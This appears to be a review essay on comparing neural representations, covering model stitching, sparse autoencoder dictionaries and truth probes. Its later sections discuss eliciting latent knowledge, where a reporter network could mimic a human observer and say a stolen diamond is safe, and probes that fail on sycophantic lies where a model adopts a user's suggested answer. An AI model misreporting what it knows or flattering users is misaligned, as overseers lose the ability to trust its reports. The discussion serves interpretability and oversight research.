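Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, kept the stitch simple so that it could do little computation of its own. For image networks, its core was one linear map applied at every position in the image. They argued that stitching would fail if two networks had very different internal representations, and suggested that all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, then got high accuracy even when they joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They still concluded that if two representations can serve similar purposes, they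 encode similar information in some sense.

Networks D and A are a counterexample. If D is the sender and A is the receiver, the stitch can turn D's single number s into the pair (s, 0). A then adds the two numbers and gives the right output for every input, even though D lacks most of the information that A normally stores.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found the same problem in trained networks. Using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, they trained one network to recognise the digit when the colour was random and another to recognise the colour when the digit was random. Then they stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

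Because the colour network might have passed on some information about shapes, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network that had seen only grey digits, again using plain patches to train and test the stitch. The combination was right every time, while the receiver had scored 99 per cent on its own task. They also replaced the sender with random noise, picking a random vector for each of ten classes and making 6,000 noisy copies of each. When they stitched these into the digit network, this also worked fully.

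Results with larger networks were similar but depended on the layer. Noise stitched into a network that recognises photographs gave about 4 to 5 per cent accuracy at the two earliest points and 97 to 100 per cent at the four later ones. The receiver's own accuracy was 76 per cent. In another test, the sender recognised photographs and the receiver recognised birdsong. Each of ten kinds of photograph was assigned to a bird, and a stitch just before the final layer gave 88 per cent accuracy, higher than the receiver's 78 per cent on songs.

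Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases because the sender's vectors form tight clusters, so the stitch only has to move each cluster to where the receiver gives the required answer. Accuracy fell as they added more noise around each cluster. Failure is also hard to interpret, since training may just not have found a good stitch.

The tests with plain patches, noise and birdsong depart from the method Bansal and colleagues proposed, because the stitch learned a different task from the receiver's. The first experiment is closer to that method, but if every digit always has its own colour, we can work out either from the other, so on those images they carry the same information in Wetzel's sense. We then can't tell a network that uses digits from one that uses colours, whichever maps we choose, unless we also test them on images where the digits and colours don't match as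 usual.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading results to ignoring each network's invariances, the changes to an input that don't affect it. According to the paper, training the stitch to produce the right final output can be too loose, while training it to reproduce the receiver's activations can be too strict, because some differences between activations don't matter to later layers. The paper proposes training the stitched network to match the receiver's activity from the stitch up to the last layer before the output. The result therefore depends on both which maps we allow and what we train them to match.

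### Matching any network to any algorithm

The stitches in these experiments were close to linear. With unrestricted maps, tests of whether a network runs an algorithm can become meaningless, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If any invertible function may serve as the map at each layer, a network matches every algorithm for its task under five conditions:

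- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives each input its own vector.
- In every layer, there are activation vectors that lead to each possible answer.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with one unit for each variable, in an order that follows the computation, and at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

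A match here means that the network passes every interchange intervention, a test in which we copy part of its activity on one input into its run on another. The proof builds the algorithm into the map. Since each vector identifies its input, the map can set one coordinate to the value that the algorithm's variable has for that input and use the other coordinates to record the input itself. A swap then usually produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

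Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable, and prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second if its numbers have unlimited precision. But the theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. The evidence about untrained networks comes from experiments, which used reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps.

One experiment used Geiger and colleagues' task with two pairs of objects. For the algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair, linear maps were much less accurate at the third layer of a trained network than at earlier layers. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the swaps.

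The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task Sun and Toneva also used, in which a model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. The algorithm checks whether the names recur in their original order and uses the result to choose between them. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet non-linear maps passed all the swaps in untrained models of every size. Linear maps came close only in fully trained models.

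In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to decide whether P and Q are both true or Q and R are both true. They trained some networks to use an algorithm that checks the two combinations separately, and others to use one that checks that Q is true and that at least one of P and R is. At the layer the researchers had trained, linear maps matched each network perfectly to its own algorithm, but to the other algorithm for only about 75 or 65 per cent of swaps. Non-linear maps matched each network almost equally well to both algorithms, and so lost a real difference between the networks.

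The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and training may not find it. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Non-linear maps scored about 50 per cent for this algorithm, no better than guessing. They could fit more than 99 per cent of the swaps with 1,000 training examples, but at most 55 per cent with 1.28 million.

Learned maps can also fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the untrained Pythia model to the algorithm. In the fully trained model, non-linear maps still worked perfectly and linear ones worked fairly well. The earlier success with untrained models had apparently depended on using the same names in training and testing.

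The same kind of problem arises in philosophical debates about computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive definition of running a program, far too many physical systems run far too many programs. One common reply was that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that this reply does not defeat the theorem, which concerns interventions and therefore causes.

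The theorem also parallels Hudetz's objection to categorical equivalence, though Sutter and colleagues don't make the comparison. Someone chooses the map to fit the algorithm, much as Weatherall chose the arrows between structureless points to fit a theory. For networks, Rosenstock's answer to Hudetz would mean choosing a class of maps before looking at the results.

### Deciding what two descriptions share

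Philosophers of physics disagree about how much we need to know before we treat a difference as notation. Ehrenfels (2025), in *The Epistemology of Equivalence*, discusses theories with symmetries. These theories allow histories that agree on everything measurable but differ in some other way, such as absolute velocity in Newton's theory. Interpretationalists hold that we may immediately regard such histories as the same. Motivationalists are also suspicious of the undetectable quantity, but they think we need a coherent account of what the histories have in common before we regard them as the same.

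Ehrenfels defends a moderate motivationalism, and the history of Newton's theory helps explain why. Leibniz denied that bodies have absolute velocities and held that only their distances from one another are real. But nobody could rebuild Newton's predictions from distances alone. Physicists needed centuries, and the idea of spacetime, to describe a world with Newton's motions but no absolute velocities. Until then, someone who discarded absolute velocity had a theory that made the right predictions but no trustworthy explanation of them. Ehrenfels therefore asks for a reformulated theory without the suspect quantity, not just a sketch of what it would describe. Interpretationalists can reply that Leibniz was right about absolute velocity all along.

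We can ask the same question about each class of maps, though Ehrenfels doesn't discuss neural networks. If we allow only reorderings, two matching networks share an unlabeled diagram of units and connections. If we allow linear maps, they share the set of quantities that a linear probe can read, and which of those quantities becomes the output. In A, B and C, a linear probe can read every weighted sum of x1 and x2, and the output is x1 + x2. If we allow arbitrary invertible functions, matching layers need only distinguish the same inputs. When a layer gives every input its own vector, the raw input matches it too, so the match doesn't tell us what the network has computed. A motivationalist would have good reason to exclude this class.

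We can also justify a class of maps by what it lets us predict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very contrived, but argues that this explains little, because a good explanation should help predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. A match is poor evidence that a network uses an algorithm if the same class of maps also matches that algorithm to untrained networks, or to networks built to use a different one.

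Different predictions can require different classes of maps. A, B and C match under linear maps, but the same training step on the input (2, 1) raised their outputs for (1, 2) by different amounts. In each network, the rise is 0.1 times the dot product of the activation vectors for the two inputs. Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, but other linear maps can change them. If we divide B's stored numbers by √2 and multiply its output weights by √2, its vectors become a rotation and reflection of A's, and the same step raises its output as much as A's. Linear maps are therefore suitable for studying what information is available to the next layer, but they allow too much freedom for predicting how these networks will learn.

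## Whether there is one right way to divide a network's activity into concepts

An invertible linear map from one layer to another pairs every direction in the first with a direction in the second, including directions that don't correspond to anything we would call a concept. Networks A and B match in this way, even though no unit in A stores the same quantity as any unit in B. So to tell whether two networks share the concept of a diamond, we need to know which parts of each layer are the concepts, not just that the layers match as wholes.

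In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions in activation space rather than single units, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. Its encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder then uses that list to rebuild x as closely as it can:

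f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are fixed shifts, and σ is a function that sets many of the numbers to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the larger network's activation space. These directions are the items of the dictionary, and f(x) gives the amount of each item in the sum. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

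loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. S measures how much of the dictionary is in use, often by adding up the numbers in f(x), and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A popular variant called TopK needs no penalty, because it keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

The method assumes that a network may encode many thousands of features in a vector of 768 numbers, but that any one sentence involves only a few of those features. If each feature has its own direction, a short sum of the right directions describes the sentence. A dictionary that gives short and accurate sums for all sentences should then contain those directions.

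*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes researchers who hoped to use sparse autoencoders to list every feature in a model, and perhaps to check that the model will never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the items on such a list canonical units. The list would have to be unique and complete, and no item on it could break down into simpler ones. If every network had such a list, we could compare two networks by comparing their lists.

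### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary items, on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Both received the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Because the order of items in a dictionary is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair items across the two dictionaries one to one, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They counted an item as shared if its encoder and decoder weights were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

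Only 42 per cent of the items were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 items trained on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, 30 per cent were shared. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the items in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched items had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

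In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on a layer of GPT-2. They used the same threshold but compared only the decoder directions. About 52 per cent of items reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Agreement was higher than in the Pythia dictionaries, perhaps partly because the GPT-2 dictionaries were smaller. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between small dictionaries than between large ones.

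Removing the stable items harmed the reconstruction of the activation vectors and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable items were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of items were still unstable.

The unstable items differed from seed to seed but occupied much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were spread through the space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly from every seed. Items in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found largely the same plane. Similarly,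 A and B describe the same plane with different axes.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary can contain items that a smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, and copied items from the larger dictionaries into the smaller ones. If an item improved the reconstruction, they took it to carry new information. Of the 1,536 items in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-item dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

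Other items in larger dictionaries are more specific versions of existing ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, one item responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three such items: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for text encoded in base64.

Splitting can happen because it lowers the loss, so it needn't reveal anything about the network. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six items, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square as blue plus square. A dictionary with nine items, one for each coloured shape, describes it with a single item. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, the amounts in the first description add up to 2. The second description needs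 only one amount, √2 or about 1.41, along a direction of length 1. Both dictionaries rebuild the vector exactly, so the smaller total gives the nine-item dictionary the lower loss, even though the network combines only six features.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 items and used about four to describe each direction. The item for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a breakdown like this, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching dictionary item from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

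This is good evidence that items in large dictionaries overlap in meaningful ways, but weaker evidence about the network's own units, because the breakdown accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. The second autoencoder also had a sparsity constraint, which could favour combinations as the first one's did.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the differences between dictionaries are compatible with a single correct list. They assume that every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most K directions from a total of M, that the directions are distinct enough for the sum to determine the weights, and that every combination of K directions occurs with enough variety in the weights. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K directions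 at a time. Any dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must sometimes use at least 2K of them, and any with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order.

In the paper's example, our only word for a tree means "tree by a sidewalk", so we need a second word to cancel the "sidewalk" part whenever a tree stands alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better.

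The nine coloured shapes don't contradict the theorem, even though they describe every picture with one item instead of two, because the example breaks the theorem's assumptions. Blue and square are either present or absent, never in varying amounts, and no shape is both red and blue. Real text breaks the assumptions too, because no collection of text contains every combination of features, and some features always come with others. For example, a passage about John Coltrane is also about jazz. Another theorem covers simple hierarchies of this kind, but it determines only when each item is active, not its direction. The case for atomic features therefore depends heavily on experiments.

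Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items on two models that turn each text into a single vector, one from the Gemini family and one called Nemotron. About 70 per cent of the items in the 4,096-item dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of items matched. At most 15 per cent of principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, matched.

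Splitting also reversed in some cases. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, one item responded to nearly all words beginning with "a". At 2,048 items, there were separate items for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general item responded to only 24 to 39 per cent of words beginning with "a". At 131,072 items, it again responded to more than 90 per cent of them, alongside the specific items. But the smaller autoencoders could use only 32 items at a time, while the largest could use 128. When all could use 128, the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared, so the limit on active items probably caused much of the splitting.

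### Features shared between models

Directions in two different models can't be compared directly, so Peng and colleagues compared how active each item was on the same texts. Of the roughly 131,000 items in each model's dictionary, 11,000 matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 with at least 0.5. The shared items included mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant. It is impressive that two models share such specific features, but the 11,000 closer matches are only 8 per cent of each dictionary. We can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the models unless we know how many items would match between two dictionaries of this size for the same model.

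Training a single dictionary for several models avoids having to match separate dictionaries afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains one for four language models from different families, each with about a billion weights. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, so each item has a separate direction in each model. During training, the 128 items used for a piece of text are often selected jointly across the models, and each model's numbers must also help rebuild the other models' vectors.

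The shared dictionary accounted for 96.6 per cent as much variation as separate dictionaries did. When each model's encoder independently selected 128 items, the four selections had 59 items in common on average. Ognev and colleagues could also add a new model without changing the dictionary, by training only an encoder and a decoder for it. When they left out one of the four models and added it later, the shared dictionary worked about 98 per cent as well for that model as a dictionary trained for it alone.

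These results show that one dictionary can serve several models, but not that the models had the same units to begin with, because training rewarded agreement. The models also used the items somewhat differently. Scores for how an item affected the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. If an item's content lies in its role, many shared items would therefore have only partly the same content. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also fitted a single dictionary to four models. For 590 candidate items, it compared the inputs that activated each item most strongly in different models, and the median overlap was 57 per cent.

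### Why the dictionaries disagree

One explanation for why sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree is that networks do have a single correct list of concepts, but the autoencoders may be poor at finding it. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs*, using artificial vectors made from a known list of directions. TopK autoencoders recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.98 when the list had 3,072 of them, but only 0.18 when it had 12,288. Across their tests, methods that recovered the list badly also tended to give different dictionaries from different seeds. We should therefore expect an inadequate method to give inconsistent results even when a correct list exists.

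Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for the best sparse description of each vector. The search recovered the known list almost perfectly in all sixteen settings they tried. On four small real models, dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84. That is 18 per cent higher than the average of six existing methods, but only 2 per cent higher than the best of them.

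Better agreement between seeds didn't remove the effect of dictionary size. In an image model, the new method found one item for golden retrievers in a small dictionary, but six related items in a larger one, for things like fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Two standard methods kept almost the same general item at both sizes. Agreement can also come from how researchers set up a test. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), one type of autoencoder seemed stable because its runs all started from the same directions.

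Paulo and Belrose instead regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a list of the features that the model really uses. The strongest form of this view is that the network has no privileged units. Gerasimov and colleagues' results count against the strong form. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, few dictionary items were stable, whereas about half were stable for the trained model. Training evidently gives a network some structure that favours certain directions over others.

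A network's structure may also rule out most divisions but leave several that are equally good. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* for features that vary continuously or in a cycle. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a dictionary can describe the circle with two axes, which could point in many directions, or with a separate item for each day. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the basic unit is the circle itself. They found that moving a model's activations from Wednesday's position to Thursday's changed its predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use the positions in between.

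*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, likewise interprets low similarity between seeds, about 0.35 on average, as a sign of different but equally valid divisions. Choi and colleagues' artificial data show that low similarity alone doesn't justify this conclusion.

### Coloured shapes and Morita equivalence

None of these papers makes the comparison, but having several equally good divisions resembles Morita equivalence, under which theories with different basic objects can be equivalent if we can construct each theory's objects from the other's. We can construct coloured shapes from a dictionary of colours and shapes by taking pairs, and we can construct colours from a dictionary of coloured shapes by treating all the blue items as one, all the red items as one, and so on. The directions help us identify which items share a colour, because the step from red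 square to blue square is the same as the step from red circle to blue circle. The six-item dictionary of colours and shapes and the nine-item dictionary of coloured shapes could then be two descriptions of the same content.

This works only if each picture contains one shape. Suppose a picture contains a blue square and a red circle, and the network adds up the directions for blue, square, red and circle. It would store the same vector for a picture of a blue circle and a red square. The six-item dictionary correctly describes this vector as a mixture of two colours and two shapes. The nine-item dictionary can describe it as either pair of coloured shapes, and both descriptions wrongly suggest that the network has stored which colour goes with which shape. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove the related result that even if every seed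 led to the same dictionary, two encoders could describe the same vectors with different items and be equally accurate.

We can't call two ways of dividing a network's activity into concepts equally good just because they reconstruct the same vectors. We should also be able to construct the concepts in each from those in the other, even when features appear in new combinations.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

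To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train several equally accurate dictionaries of different sizes and with different seeds for one network, and add a control set of random directions from the same part of the activation space. They would write a short description of each direction based on some texts, then strengthen that direction on other texts and test how well the description predicts the change in the output.

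If the random directions did as well as the dictionary items, the network would have no privileged units, at least for predicting its behaviour. If one dictionary did best, and better methods kept finding it from new seeds, the tool would have caused the earlier disagreement. If several dictionaries did equally well, beat the random directions and could be translated into one another even for new combinations of features, there would be several good ways to divide the activity. The answer could differ between parts of one network. Common features might each have their own direction, while the rarer ones that share a plane might not.

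Sutter and colleagues' logic networks would be a good first test, because each learned a known algorithm in training. If the variables of that algorithm did no better than random directions in the experiment, we couldn't trust its results for a language model.

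## What this means for finding a model's beliefs

Even if we found a network's concept of a diamond, we wouldn't know whether the network believes a particular diamond is in a particular vault. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" involve the same concepts, and a network could represent either one as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers (2025) therefore argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to find propositional attitudes as well as concepts. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as belief or desire.

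Many philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs in the full human sense. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. "Belief" has this broader sense below.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that receives a camera's video so far and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good.

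Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it, the predictor must somehow have represented what would happen to the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts when its ordinary output doesn't reveal them.

An obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's activations. People label simple cases where they can tell what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. This training could produce either of two very different reporters.

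- The direct translator finds whatever corresponds to the diamond in the predictor's model of the world and reports where it is. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator looks for a diamond at the points inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the plan and the videos from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

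| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | a diamond | it is there | it is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | an empty stand | it is gone | it is gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | a diamond | it is gone | it is there |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and the reporters agree on both. If people label the last case at all, they will get it wrong, which favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

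The two reporters fit all the labels equally well, much as rival physical theories can fit all the data, though Christiano and colleagues don't make this comparison. Unlike empirically equivalent theories, the reporters differ in a way that someone could check by opening the vault. We also can't dismiss their disagreement as superfluous structure, as Norton does with absolute rest, because the diamond is either there or not. But we can't check the result of a plan before the AI has carried it out, and for some plans we wouldn't know what to check.

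### Attempts to favour the translator

One remedy is to have someone secretly plan a theft and label the result. The planner knows about the picture in front of the camera even if an observer would miss it, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some answers wrong. But a reporter that searched for every trick a person could understand would still get them all right, and would fail only later, when a plan relied on physics that nobody knows.

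AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may uncover facts more efficiently than any process of explaining them to people. People could also adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but it might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, which is the problem the diamond-making agent had.

Another option is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translation also becomes more complicated as the predictor's model grows, with no obvious limit.

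We could instead penalise a reporter for relying on the last steps of the predictor's calculation. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and decides later whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so a reporter trained to answer early could say that the diamond is safe.

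The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a random number to pick a possible world that fits the video. So changing the predictor's activations can change a reporter's answers even if the reporter doesn't translate them.

All these are worst-case arguments. They show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it would.

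### What it takes to find a belief

To establish that the predictor believes the diamond is gone, we have to answer three questions.

- Does the model encode the proposition, so that we could recover it from the activations?
- Does the model treat the proposition as true? A model reading a crime novel may encode that someone has stolen a diamond without taking it as a fact about the world.
- Is it the proposition we mean? A pattern that occurred in training whenever the diamond was gone could stand for an empty stand in the video.

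Chalmers makes a related distinction between theories of content based on what a state correlates with (information) and theories based on what the state does afterwards (use). Many theories now combine the two.

*Represented but misread* (2026) shows that a language model can encode whether a statement is true without using that information reliably in its answers. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in every model, but the answers of two base models did not. The paper scores this separation with d′, which is 0 if the answers don't distinguish true from false statements and negative if they tend to be the wrong way round. The answers scored 0.80 for the base version of OLMo 2 and −0.88 for the base version of Apertus. Further training raised OLMo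 2's score to 3.10 while the probe's score stayed at 4.54, so the training changed how the model used information it already had.

### Probes for truth

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They run each one through the model and record an activation vector, usually at the last token. Then they look for weights w that make

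p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where h is the activation vector minus the average vector. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction.

The usual score for a probe is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe that always gives the false statement the higher value has an AUC of 0.

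In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to train a probe for truth without labels. They trained it to be coherent, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1, and penalized it for giving both a probability of one half. These conditions don't single out truth. If p and q add up to 1, so do 1 − p and 1 − q, so a probe that classifies truths as false and falsehoods as true is equally coherent. So is a probe for any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of being true in some other possible world, and note that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

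### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: what we read off the representation is mostly true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent. Rewording a statement doesn't change them, negating it reverses them, and they also cover combinations such as "A and B".
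- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to say.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to look up. Truth also matches what a well-informed person would conclude about these facts, so such a test can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

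Coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd. Uniformity mostly benefits us. A model could track the truth in a different way for every subject, but then we couldn't read its beliefs about subjects we had no labels for.

### Negation and rewording

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe.

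The layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. From the fourth layer onward, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on other plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they usually scored false statements above true ones, as if those layers represented the link between Paris and France but not the negation. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both plain and negated statements.

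Poulis and colleagues still had trouble with harder statements, such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the layer held some information about the truth of the longer claims, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model could answer these questions correctly, so part of the difficulty may be that it couldn't.

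Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, changed their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score couldn't just mean that an old probe's direction no longer fit. On simple statements in their original form, the probes' AUC was at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1. In all four model families they tested, AUC fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. They conclude that the models' knowledge itself depends on familiar wording. The typo results may not support this conclusion, because a model can know a fact but fail to understand a garbled sentence about it.

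### New subjects and new kinds of lie

The results on uniformity are mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in a model with 70 billion weights on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the others, but all of them did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUC of about 0.55.

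To collect such lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed to be an expert and suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind. In those cases, a probe that detected no lie would have been correct. To decide whether a probe for beliefs has failed, we need to know what the model believes, which is what the probe was supposed to measure.

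One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues infer that the model has a general truth direction that narrower training misses. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports large drops in performance even for probes trained on a mixture of tasks, but unlike Ying and colleagues' probe, these were tested on a task left out of their training. Anyone looking for a model's beliefs about a new subject also has to rely on a probe trained on other subjects.

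*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe had an AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on more than one dataset raised the scores of three instruction-trained models by 23 to 42 points, but hardly helped the older GPT-2 models.

A low score is also easier to interpret if we know how well a probe could do from the words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49. When both were trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording classifier scored 0, and the probes scored 0.07 in one model and 0.55 in a larger one. The Spanish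 result is good evidence that the models encode something more general than wording, but on "smaller than", even the larger model's 0.55 is barely better than guessing.

### Why perpendicular directions prove little

Some researchers infer from the angles between probes that models have several notions of truth. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the directions for three tasks were close to perpendicular in most cases, and no pair in any of five models had a cosine above 0.31.

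But angles between probes depend on the coordinates. To read x1 and x2 from network A, which stores (x1, x2), we use the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Network C stores (x1 + x2, x2), so the weights for the same two quantities are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and their cosine is −0.71.

Ying and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem. For two probes with weights u and v, it is

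(u · Σv) / √((u · Σu) × (v · Σv)),

where Σ is a table showing how the entries of the activation vectors vary together in the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, so an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect it. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would work on a new dataset (R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). But that is nearly inevitable. If one probe separates the true statements in a dataset from the false ones, another probe with similar scores must separate most of them too.

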